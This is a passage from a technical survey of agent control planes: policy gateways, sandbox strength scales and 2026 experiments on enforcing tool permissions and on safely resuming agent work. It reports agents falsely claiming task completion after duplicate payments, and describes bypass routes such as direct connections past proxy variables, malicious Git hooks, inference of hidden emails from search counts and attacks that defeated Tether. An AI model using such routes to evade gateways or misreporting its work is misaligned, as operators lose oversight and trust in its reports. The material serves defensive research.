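A policy engine, software that allows or blocks actions according to written rules, checks each call at the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the release of AWS's engine to all customers in March. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the engine blocks every tool by default. A "permit" rule opens a tool under stated conditions, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permit. The list of tools that the gateway gives the agent also omits any that the rules would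 always block.

Administrators write the rules in Cedar, a language without loops or stored state. These limits let other software prove facts about a set of rules, such as whether a change makes it more permissive. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to an exception in a discount rule. This makes the exception narrower, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused now gets the discount, even though the change looks like a tightening. The analysis finds this automatically. That comes close to meeting Anderson's third requirement for the rules, but not for the rest of the system.

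The gateway is the only opening if the operator sets up the network that way. Browser Use also runs its agents on AgentCore but allows them other connections. AWS says the policy engine covers tool traffic that goes through the gateway, a narrower claim than Brooker's.

Brooker's reasoning supports a check outside the agent, but not necessarily a single service that does all the checking, because each tool could enforce its own limits. AWS makes a more practical argument for centralising, that checks scattered across many tools are hard to audit and manage.

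### What a refund rule guarantees

Brooker's example is an agent that handles refunds. The rule limits each refund to the original purchase price and allows only one refund per order. If the gateway enforces this correctly, no prompt can get more than $40 out of a $40 order, and nobody has to predict which tricks an attacker will try. For *n* orders with prices *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the total refund *R* has a firm upper limit:

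*R* ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

That limit can be high. Suppose the agent can reach 10,000 orders with an average price of $40. An attacker who misleads it could cause $400,000 in refunds, all within the rule. The rule also doesn't require the customer to have returned anything, or the money to go back to the card used for the purchase. It limits the size of a mistake on each order, but the agent still decides whether a refund is justified.

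The Cedar code that Brooker prints is weaker than the rule in the text. It permits a refund if the user is "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500, and it doesn't check the purchase price or earlier refunds. An agent could therefore refund $499 on a $40 order 20 times, for a total of $9,980. Brooker offers the code only to show what a policy looks like, but someone who copied it would have no cap on total refunds.

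To enforce the full rule, the gateway needs facts that the model can't influence. AWS makes this distinction for a discount rule, where the customer's tier comes from a signed token but the model supplies the order quantity. If the gateway took the purchase price from the model's tool call, a misled model could write a higher price. So the gateway has to look up the price in the shop's records, which adds another service that must be correct and available.

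It also needs information about earlier refunds. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes newer rules that can add up earlier calls, but only within one session, and the caller chooses the session ID. If two refund requests for the same order arrive together and the gateway checks both before recording either, both can pass, so the gateway has to check and record each request in a single step.

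The refund service may be a better place for this rule. It has the prices and the refund history, and it handles every refund, including those that staff make without an agent. Brooker notes that online services generally already assume badly behaved clients and limit their access. A central gateway is more useful for rules that no single tool can apply, such as a budget across several services.

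### Settings that an agent can ignore

Sandboxes often send traffic through a gateway by setting an environment variable such as `HTTP_PROXY` to the gateway's address. Git and most package managers follow this setting, but a program can open a network connection directly without using it. If a planted instruction leads the discount agent to write such a program, the program can bypass the gateway and send out the shop's code, and the gateway's log will not record it.

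The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a framework for comparing sandboxes, has a strength scale that separates this kind of control from stronger ones. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026.

| Score | Who or what enforces the limit | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | The sandbox can reach any address |
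| 1, cooperative | The sandboxed program, if it follows the setting | A proxy address in an environment variable |
| 2, software | A separate program that the agent can't get around from inside, but the operator can reconfigure | The system redirects all traffic to a proxy that inspects it |
| 3, kernel | The operating-system kernel, with limits that even the operator can't loosen during the session | A kernel filter on addresses and ports |
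| 4, structural | The design, because the resource doesn't exist in the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

Cooperative controls always score 1, however sophisticated the proxy is. They fail Anderson's first requirement because the program under control decides whether to call the monitor. The proxy variable becomes useful once the network blocks every other route. An operator can test the block from inside the sandbox by removing the variable and trying to connect to an outside address, which should fail.

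A higher score isn't always better for the operator. A policy engine scores 2, partly because the operator can change its rules while it is running, but the operator needs this ability to withdraw a right quickly. A kernel filter scores 3 but checks only addresses and ports. Telling a harmless download from an upload of the shop's code requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic and so has access to everything the agent sends. A credential proxy outside the sandbox scores the full 4 but doesn't prevent misuse.

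A sandbox that is strong in one layer can also be weak in others. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a post by the framework's creator, calls the most common set-up, a strong virtual machine with an open network and credentials inside, "a false sense of security". The post gives the sandbox provider E2B a 4 for isolating code, because it uses Firecracker, and a 1 for handling secrets, because the agent can read them from environment variables. The post's scores need some caution because, as TechRadar's contributor points out, most come from product documentation and not from tests.

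### Downtime and delay

A gateway that carries live requests adds its own failures to those of the services behind it. For example, if the gateway and the model service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are running, and the agent can work, about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999). Adding the gateway therefore raises expected downtime over a 30-day month from 43 minutes to 86.

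Most control planes have more parts than this. If every request needs a gateway, a policy engine, a credential vault, a session database and a model, and each is available 99.9% of the time, the whole chain is available about 99.5% of the time, or down for roughly three and a half hours a month.

Spare copies help a lot if they fail independently. If two gateways are each down 0.1% of the time and either can do the work alone, both are down at once only one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001). But identical copies often run the same software and load the same rules, so one faulty rule can stop both, and then the calculation no longer applies.

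The delay depends on how often the agent crosses the boundary. If each trip through the gateway adds 20 milliseconds, 200 tool calls add 4 seconds. If the model takes 3 seconds before each call, the task already lasts ten minutes, so the gateway adds less than 1%, which supports Cundric's view that the hop is negligible. But an agent installing packages might perform 10,000 small file operations. Sending each one through the gateway would add 200 seconds, while a local disk would complete them all in one second, at an assumed 0.1 milliseconds each.

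Designers can avoid this by sending one command that performs all 10,000 operations inside the sandbox. The delay falls back to 20 milliseconds, but the gateway then checks only that command. In practice, complete mediation applies only to what crosses the sandbox's boundary.

### One large target or many small ones

Moving credentials into one service protects them from the sandboxes but lets an attacker who breaks into that service take them all. Suppose there are *N* sandboxes, each working with an account worth *L*, and an attacker breaks into any given sandbox with probability *p* in a year. If each sandbox holds the key to its own account, the expected yearly loss is *NpL*. If one service holds all the keys and an attacker breaks into it with probability *q* in a year, the expected yearly loss is *NqL*. Centralising reduces the expected loss if *q* is smaller than *p*.

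The figures below are illustrative. They are based on 1,000 sandboxes, $1,000 per account, and a yearly chance of a break-in of 1% for each sandbox and 0.1% for each central service, with all break-ins independent of one another.

| Where the keys are | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing the full $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A different key in each sandbox | $10,000 | Practically zero |
| One key to all accounts, copied into every sandbox | About $1 million | More than 99.99% |
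| One central service | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ten central services with 100 keys each | $1,000 | Practically zero, but a 1% chance of losing at least $100,000 |

The central service has a tenth of the expected loss of separate keys. But with separate keys, the operator would lose about ten accounts in a typical year and almost never many more, while the central service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything. An operator who couldn't survive a $1 million loss might reasonably prefer separate keys despite their higher expected loss. Splitting the central service into ten would reduce the size of the worst likely loss but make such losses more frequent.

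The second row is closer to what happens when a developer puts the company's main key into a standard sandbox image, where a break-in at any one of the 1,000 sandboxes exposes every account. The central service is better than that setup on both measures.

The model leaves out misuse. Someone who takes over a sandbox can still send requests through the gateway until the session ends. If this misuse costs $200 per takeover, it adds $2,000 a year and brings the central design's total to $3,000. The central design then costs less than separate keys only if *q* is below 0.8%.

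The assumption of independence is doubtful as well. Sandboxes that start from the same image have the same flaws, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into all of them. *q* probably also rises with the number of keys in the service. Anderson observed in 1972 that gathering data and control in one machine made it "a uniquely attractive target". Saltzer and Schroeder likewise recommend minimising any mechanism that all users share and depend on. A central gateway follows their principle of complete mediation but goes against this one.

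### When the check can't run

A request will eventually reach the gateway while the policy engine is down. The gateway can fail closed by refusing the request, which keeps the rules in force but stops the agents' outside work. Or it can fail open by letting the request through, which lets the agents keep working without rules and gives an attacker a reason to overload the policy engine first.

Saltzer and Schroeder favour designs that refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a design usually blocks somebody's legitimate work, and that person complains. If the design permits everything except what a rule forbids, a mistake usually allows access that should have been refused, and this may go unnoticed.

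AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a case where the company chose to fail closed. If an administrator changes the rules that depend on earlier calls, the history of each open session no longer matches them. The service ends those sessions instead of deciding on inconsistent data. The agent's next request then fails, and the agent has to start a new session, possibly in the middle of a long task.

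Operators can make the choice separately for each kind of action. A refund can usually wait ten minutes, so the gateway can refuse it, while reading public documentation may be harmless enough to allow. Refusing isn't always safe, because an agent that has taken the shop offline to update its database needs permission for the command that brings the shop back. If the gateway that holds the credentials is down, the operator has no choice, because nothing else can add the key to a request.

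Saving earlier decisions can keep the system working through a short outage. For example, the gateway could save for five minutes the decision that a session may push to a branch, so that it doesn't have to query the policy engine for each push. But this delays revocation, the withdrawal of a right. If the operator withdraws the right just after the gateway has saved the decision, an agent that pushes ten times a minute could make 50 more pushes. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save the results of checks. Copying the rules to several gateways causes a similar delay, because a gateway that loses contact with the others must either continue with old rules or stop.

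Some decisions are unsafe to reuse. Permission to refund $40 on one order doesn't cover $400 on another, so the gateway has to match every detail of the request before reusing a decision. If each order is limited to one refund, even an identical request needs a new check, because the first refund uses up the limit.

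## Experiments on enforcing permissions outside the agent

In 2026 several research groups built policy engines that sit between an agent and its tools. The groups measured two things that reasoning about a limit, such as a refund limit at a gateway, doesn't show: how often real agents run into such limits, and how much work they lose to them.

One of the most detailed tests comes from Redpanda Data, which runs its own version of the system in production. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) calls the design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. A proxy outside the agent holds the rules and handles both the agent's requests and the responses to them.

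### A grant that agent rules can only narrow

Suppose the web shop tracks its bugs in Jira, a ticketing system, and a developer asks the agent to summarise the open checkout bugs. The agent's service account can read every project in the company, so Jira would also accept a request for the payroll team's tickets.

The proxy checks each call against two policies. The owner policy, set by the person responsible for the data, defines the most that any agent may do with it. The agent policy applies to one registered agent and can only narrow those permissions. A developer who writes a careless agent policy therefore can't give the agent access that the owner policy doesn't allow.

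Every call starts out denied. If the owner policy permits it, either policy can still refuse it or hold it until somebody approves. The proxy then narrows the request before forwarding it. Say the agent sends a query *q*, and the owner policy allows *n* records and a set of fields *O*. The agent policy adds a condition *t* (only the checkout team's tickets), a cap of 100 records and its own set of fields *A*. The agent then gets:

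- the tickets that match *q* AND *t*
- at most min(*n*, 100) of them
- only the fields in *O* ∩ *A*, which are those in both sets

Millstone and colleagues prove that each operation can only shrink what the agent gets, and that the order in which the proxy applies the rules makes no difference. The main conditions for these proofs are that every call goes through the proxy, that the platform supplies the agent's identity, and that the proxy's description of Jira's data is correct.

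Before passing a response back, the proxy removes forbidden records and fields, masks values such as email addresses, and searches the remaining text for patterns that look like credentials. A gateway that could only allow or deny responses would have to withhold a whole ticket if its description contained a key.

### 3,621 trials on mock ticketing systems

The researchers wrote 71 tasks for mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, another system for handling requests within a company, and filled the mock systems with invented records. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the tasks. The main comparison was between a baseline agent, which had six data-handling rules in its prompt but nothing to enforce them, and an agent with the same prompt and the proxy. Including some further comparisons, the researchers tested 17 combinations of model and set-up and ran each task three times in each,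 for a total of 3,621 trials.

A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data entered the model's prompt, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The proxy cut the trace failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

The rules in the prompt mostly affected the final answer. They reduced the share of trials with an exact protected value in the answer from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules and none with the proxy. In a comparison on one of the four models, 58.6% of trials were still trace failures when a second model reviewed the agent's messages, because the reviewer acted only after the data had reached the model or the change had gone through.

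The raw drop of 57 points weights a few scenarios heavily, because 23 of the 35 scenarios contain a single task and the largest contains 12. When every scenario counts equally, the drop is 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

For 20 of the tasks, an attacking model could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 74.9% of completed runs against the prompt alone and in 0.9% against the proxy. The attacker had no information about the policy and didn't probe the proxy's software, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

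### Fewer tasks finished, more finished safely

Agents with the proxy fulfilled 60.9% of requests, down from 79.1%. "Safe-useful" completion, a different measure, rose by 21.8 points.

Fulfilment includes any request the agent carried out, even one the policy should have stopped. The policy was meant to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, which nobody was there to give, so agents with the proxy fulfilled none of these 12. If the baseline agents had fulfilled all 12, that would explain about 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. The fulfilment rate with the proxy was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where it allowed the work but narrowed the data or the request, and 90.0% on the five where it changed nothing.

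Safe-useful completion excludes any job that had a trace failure or that a judge model classified as a leak. The rate was 22.0% for the baseline agents and 58.9% for the agents with the proxy. Many of the jobs that the baseline agents finished were unsafe, while almost all of those finished by the agents with the proxy were safe. With every scenario weighted equally, the gain was 21.8 points (confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). With a second judge model, the gain was 19.1 points.

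An operator shouldn't expect to lose 18 points of fulfilment in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks that the policy would affect. The loss could be much smaller for an agent that mostly does permitted work, but five untouched tasks are far too few to show how often the proxy would interfere with harmless requests.

### What still leaked

In four of the 1,065 trials with the complete proxy, the final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered the prompt. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format, so hiding one address gives little protection when the others follow a predictable pattern such as first name, dot, last name.

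Another agent used row counts to learn about hidden email addresses. The proxy removed the email field from responses, but the mock Jira still let the agent search by it. The agent searched for "@partner" and got two matches, then for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. It never received an address, but enough searches like these would reveal one. This trial doesn't count towards the 0.2% because no protected value entered the prompt or appeared in the answer.

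The proxy can't simply forbid searches on hidden fields, because the owner's own filters may depend on them. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, refusing to report on very small groups or limiting how many queries an agent can make, but they didn't test any of these. A query limit also needs a record of the agent's past actions, which the tested proxy didn't keep.

### Rules that look back

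Dogwood is a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's earlier actions. AWS open-sourced it in August 2026 (InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). AWS applies Dogwood rules at the AgentCore gateway, which gained separate rate limits at the same time (AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*).

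AWS also uses the language in Strands Box, a sandbox that so far runs only on Macs. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP servers and a network gateway. All four write to one event history, so a rule can depend on actions across different tools. For example, a rule can let an agent push code only after the tests pass, or limit its spending through a payments service to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack at most three times in ten minutes. A fourth post in that time returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of trying to get around it.

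Suppose the discount agent uploads progress reports to an outside site and also has a file, `customers.csv`, with the details of everyone whose code failed. The shop wants to allow the reports but keep the customer file from leaving. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to explain a different approach, which attaches sensitivity labels to files and updates them as data moves.

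| Step | Rule about single actions | Rule about history | Labels on files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload `report.txt` | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Copy `customers.csv` over `report.txt` | Allow | Allow, and record that the agent read a customer file | Allow, and mark `report.txt` as sensitive |
| 3. Upload `report.txt` again | Allow | Block | Block |
| 4. Upload `status.txt`, which has no customer data | Allow | Block | Allow |

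Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, so a rule based on each action alone must treat them the same way. A history rule such as "no uploads after reading a customer file" stops the leak, but also blocks the harmless upload in step 4. Labels avoid this as long as the data only moves between files. If the agent prints the customer file, the file's contents enter the prompt, and nobody can reliably trace them through a language model. Tether then treats the agent's whole context as sensitive, so the policy in the example blocks all further uploads to unapproved sites.

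A history rule also works only if the history is complete. Strands Box lets users grant an agent direct access to particular files, and the operating system enforces those grants without notifying the policy engine. If `customers.csv` is one of those files, the history never records the read and the rule never applies. If the history covers only one session and the copied report survives into the next, the new history doesn't record where the report's contents came from.

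### Keeping the history in order

Browser Use can run many copies of its control plane because none of them keeps anything between requests. History rules make this harder.

Suppose two gateways share the work. Gateway A returns the customer file and takes another 50 milliseconds to record the read. A script in the sandbox uploads the file through gateway B before the read is recorded. Both gateways apply the rule correctly, but B allows the upload because the history doesn't yet show the read.

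To prevent this, A has to record the read before it returns the file, and B has to check the latest version of the history. Spending limits also need the gateway to check and record each payment in a single step, as the refund rule did. Millstone and colleagues require every decision to read a fixed, already saved portion of the history, and decisions that could affect one another to happen one at a time. Their experiment didn't include such rules.

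The gateways can still be stateless by storing the history elsewhere, but then the gateway has to wait for that store before each decision. If the store is down, the gateway has to refuse the request or ignore the rule. Adding gateways won't speed up a session whose decisions have to happen in order. Separate sessions can have separate histories and scale as before, but a spending limit for the whole company needs one shared total.

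The history also has to come from a source the agent can't alter. In Browser Use's February design, the loop inside the sandbox supplied the conversation, so malicious code could have left out the read. A gateway that enforces history rules should keep its own record of the requests it carries.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a central server that checks tool calls from many agents against written rules, including rules about session history, and can pass doubtful calls to a model or a person. Developers add about ten lines of code to the agent's program to send each call to the server and carry out its decision. The program also supplies the agent's identity, role and trust level. This is reasonable if the program runs on a trusted server, but if generated code can modify the program, it can skip the check or claim a higher trust level. The paper reports no experiment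 with the system.

### Who writes the rules?

According to Help Net Security, Brooker acknowledges that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but says the best coding agents already write them well. AWS supplies instructions that help agents write the rules and has published a guide, *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine from Google that uses a model to write a new policy for every task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email or web page can't influence the initial policy. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices before it pays, fixes the recipient as Acme and accepts only an amount from the invoices. While the agent works, ordinary code tracks its completed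 steps and refuses any call that doesn't fit an allowed sequence.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent, then looking for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This measures the strength of the policy separately from the caution of the model, whereas most security tests mix the two by planting malicious instructions and counting how often the agent obeys. On AgentDojo, a standard set of short tasks with matching attacks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, while a plain list of permitted tools, also written by a model for each task, ruled out 83–87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attacks abused tools that the job needed. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of those 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32.4%.

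This test is stricter than a live one, because a real attacker would first have to take over the agent. The results could still be somewhat too favourable, because a model did part of the search for ways through and may have missed some.

Sapien made agents slightly less useful. Depending on the model, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without any policy. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's.

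Some of the policies were wrong. One required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury", so it blocked legitimate work. Another misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. The user notices the first kind of error because the task fails, but may never notice the second. More than 80% of the attacks that survived on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as a permitted email with harmful contents, which ordinary code can't evaluate.

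Rules that filter responses need a description of what each tool returns, and most tools don't supply one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write the description and update it whenever the tool changes. Mathematical proofs can show that the rules never let a file marked secret leave, but somebody still has to mark the right files.

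Models can write useful rules, which partly answers the objection about difficulty. Their mistakes may be tolerable for a single short task, but a person who understands the data should still check rules that permanently limit what agents can do with customer data.

### Checking what a script does

A gateway that checks tool calls has the same limitation NVIDIA warned about, because the call "run the tests" doesn't show what the tests will do. The designers of these systems have tried several ways to address this.

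AWS's Trusted Remote Execution limits scripts to Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the system, and checks every operation that a script requests against a Cedar policy (AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*). Strands Box similarly uses its own shell and Python interpreters. Both designs give the policy engine clear information about each action but restrict what the agent can run. Sistla and colleagues couldn't test Strands Box on their coding benchmarks, partly because its shell doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs.

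Tether accepts any command and runs it as a trial. The command works on a temporary layer over the file system while Tether records the command's system calls and a proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether works out from the system calls which files the command read, wrote or tried to upload. If the policy allows all of this, the changes become permanent and the requests go out. Otherwise, Tether discards both.

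Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). The language-model permission checker in Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's rules as text, it wrongly stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught fewer attacks (89.2%), and it could not detect attacks hidden in scripts.

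The score would probably be less than perfect on new tasks, because the researchers refined their 24 rules on traces from the same benchmarks. They also left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not analyse in detail, and attacks using harmful content in a permitted file. They estimate that 28.2% of the trajectories in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need a model to examine the content. The runs were recordings, so the agents could not react to a refusal.

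Seventeen of the false alarms came from commands such as a search of the whole disk. The search opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether has to treat the agent as having their contents.

### Enforcement at the edge of the machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) places the permission check at the edge of a microVM, which requires no changes to the agent. The agent's loop, tools and scripts all run inside the microVM. Anything they do to the working directory or the network crosses the edge as a file operation or a request, so the check treats scripts and tool calls alike.

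Kairos can release an action, refuse it or hold it for later. Suppose a set-up guide tells the agent to install a hook, a script that Git runs before every commit. Legitimate guides do this too, so refusing all hooks would break normal work. Kairos puts the hook in a temporary copy of the directory and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt is evidence that the hook is malicious.

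By default, a separate language model then decides whether to keep the held change, though a person could do this instead. The model reads untrusted text and can be misled, so Kairos lets it decide only about held actions and never lets it overturn a refusal. Requests that fetch information can't be held, because the agent needs the answer to continue.

On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Agents completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as the 82.7% without protection. When Kairos refused every doubtful action instead of holding it, agents completed only 42.7%, and security didn't measurably improve. Having to decide too early may therefore cause much of the loss of usefulness in a strict system.

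Holding actions works less well when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks, compared with 55.5% without protection. In a third test, an attacker that rewrote its instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, down from 52.4%. The attacks that still worked targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

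The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so none of these attacks crossed the edge of a microVM. Hempel and colleagues instead connected Kairos through an adapter that gave it the name and arguments of each tool call. The results therefore show how Kairos makes decisions when it has clearer information than it would in real use. The design gives good reason to think Kairos also catches what scripts do, but the attack tests don't measure this.

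Where permissions are enforced also affects which rules are practical. At the tool call, a gateway receives something like "refund $40 on order 1042", so an administrator can write a rule about refunds. At the edge of the machine, the same action is a web request, and the monitor has to infer the refund from it. Kairos detects sensitive data by comparing outgoing text with what the agent has read, so it would miss a key that the agent encoded before sending. It makes sense to apply business rules at the tool call and a broader limit on files and destinations at the edge.

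OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, sets these broader limits by restricting file access through the kernel and filtering network connections. Sistla and colleagues point out that it checks each action separately, so it can't track customer data from one file to another.

### More code to trust

All these systems put more code between the agent and the outside world, and an error in that code can let an attack through. Brooker acknowledges this risk in Strands Box, whose trusted computing base includes complex interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols. AWS wrote that code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily. Tether's claim depends on the host kernel, the tracing software, the file system layer, the proxy, the code that interprets the system calls, and the tools that check its proofs.

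Early versions of Tether missed hard links, which give one file a second name, and some other ways of moving data. An attacking model told to find ways around Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts. After three rounds of repairs it no longer succeeded, but the test covered only ten tasks.

A correct rule in a correct proxy can still fail because of the service behind it. In Redpanda's trials, the proxy correctly combined the agent's query with the policy's condition, but the mock ticketing system mishandled the combined query in 116 trials of the main comparison. In 65 of these, it returned a broader set of records than it should have. Leaving out all 116 trials changes the reduction in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

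A gateway adds more trusted code than a microVM needs on its own, but a microVM alone can't ensure that an agent uploads the report but not the customer file. Without a policy engine, that would depend on the language model. Sistla and colleagues point out that a bypass in ordinary code has a specific cause that engineers can fix, whereas a change to a model's prompt may still fail on a slightly different attack. That is a good reason to accept the extra code, provided the operator keeps it small and tests it. Features such as response filtering and custom interpreters make the rules more useful but the code harder to check.

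### Measured overheads

| System | Delay from checks | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | Not measured | No extra model calls |
| Sapien | Under 1 millisecond for an ordinary rule; rules that consult a model add 1.4–3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task | 43–148 seconds on average to write each task's policy |
| Kairos | About 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request | 17.7% more tokens without attacks, 33.6% more under attack |
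| Tether | Not measured, but tracing slowed the experiments | Each command needs a temporary file system layer |

Kairos's file checks add little delay because they run on the same host as the microVM. For 10,000 small file operations in the working directory, they add about 19 seconds, compared with 200 seconds for a gateway 20 milliseconds away. Operators could therefore write the rules centrally but enforce file rules on each host. None of the experiments measured a gateway shared by many agents at once, so the delay under heavy load is unknown.

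Sapien takes far longer to write a policy than to enforce it. Toolathlon tasks took 24% longer on average with Sapien than without a policy (679 seconds versus 548), even though the policies helped agents finish in fewer steps. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took up about two-thirds of the total time. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar tasks, or letting the agent start while the model is still writing the later parts of the policy.

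## Experiments on saving, resuming and undoing an agent's work

Suppose the web shop asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $500. The sandbox sends the request, the payment service takes the money, and the sandbox crashes before it can record the result. The operator starts a replacement sandbox with the same conversation, and the agent has to decide whether to pay the invoice.

If the agent records only finished actions, the replacement finds no trace of the payment and pays again. A safer method is to add an entry such as "about to pay invoice 88" to the session log before sending the request. The replacement then finds this entry but no result. The request may never have arrived, the service may have paid but its reply got lost, or the request may still be in progress. Paying again is correct only if the request never arrived, but the log looks the same in all three cases.

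A gateway that forwards the payment request makes this situation rarer, because it keeps running when the sandbox crashes and can record the reply. But the gateway can also crash, or the network can lose the reply before it reaches the gateway.

### The gap between acting and recording

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested whether it matters if a workflow performs an action before or after recording it as complete. They built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. When the workflow acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases because the agent repeated the action. When the workflow recorded completion first, recovery went wrong in 93 cases because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. The researchers caused every failure at this point, so the figures don't show how often real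 crashes happen there, but they do show that neither order makes recovery safe.

A logged intention avoids both mistakes because it doesn't claim that the action finished, but the replacement still can't tell whether it did. An idempotency key can solve this. The sender attaches this identifier to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. The control plane creates a key for invoice 88, saves it with the intention and then sends the payment request. After a crash, the replacement sends the same request with the same key. The service returns the original result if the first payment went through, and otherwise makes the payment.

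The service has to support such keys. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an operator can't make up for a missing check in the receiving service by keeping better local records.

### Is it enough to check before retrying?

Without a key, the obvious way to avoid paying twice is to look up recent payments first. Li (2026), of Microsoft, tested how well this works in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, that could lose a reply, finish a request late or receive the same request twice. Nine models carried out tasks on these services, in 25,930 runs total.

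When only the reply was missing, checking worked. The six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models in 18%. When the first request was still in progress, the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of runs because they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again.

Li proves that no checking strategy can fix this without a known limit on how long a request may take. Until a slow request finishes, every check gives the same result as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that eventually retries a lost request will therefore also retry a slow one if the delay is long enough, and then both payments go through.

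Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Keys worked much better. When Li changed the services to accept a key for every action that needed one, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with slow requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1".

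Li's agents could still see their earlier request in the conversation, but an agent restored to a point before it made the request can't. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a bank transfer. The model wrote a new reference number when it repeated the transfer, so the bank treated it as a different one. All ten restored runs paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. This was a small test with one model, but any model that has to write a request again may write it slightly differently. The researchers also looked at 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call took effect exactly once.

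The control plane should therefore create the key and store it with the logged intention, without involving the model. In Li's tests, software that automatically attached keys raised the share of fully correct runs to 99% when every service accepted the keys.

If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent may have to ask a person. Li found that agents caused fewer duplicates when a service offered no way to check (13%) than when it did (28% to 31%), because without a check they usually asked the human operator. The operator also can't rely on the agent's final message, since the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

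### LogAct's shared log

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system from Meta that builds the whole agent around logged intentions. Every action goes through four stages, and each stage ends with a new entry in a shared log:

1. **Inferring:** a driver sends the conversation to the model and logs the action that the model proposes.
2. **Voting:** one or more voters check the proposal and log their votes. A voter can be ordinary code or another model.
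3. **Deciding:** a decider applies the current voting policy and logs either a commit or an abort.
4. **Executing:** an executor carries out the committed action and logs the result.

Each log entry has a type, such as "intention", "vote" or "result", and each program can add or read only certain types. The executor runs the model's code, so it runs in a sandbox. The executor can add results but not votes, which prevents malicious code from approving its own next action. The code could still make the executor log false results.

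If the driver crashes, a new one can rebuild the conversation from the log. A new executor can't recover from the log alone, because some of the old one's actions affected outside systems. It therefore logs that it has restarted, without rerunning the last action, and the model then proposes steps to find out what happened. These steps go through the voters like any others. In the invoice example, the model would probably look up the payment first. If the payment was still in progress, that check would fail in the same way as in Li's tests.

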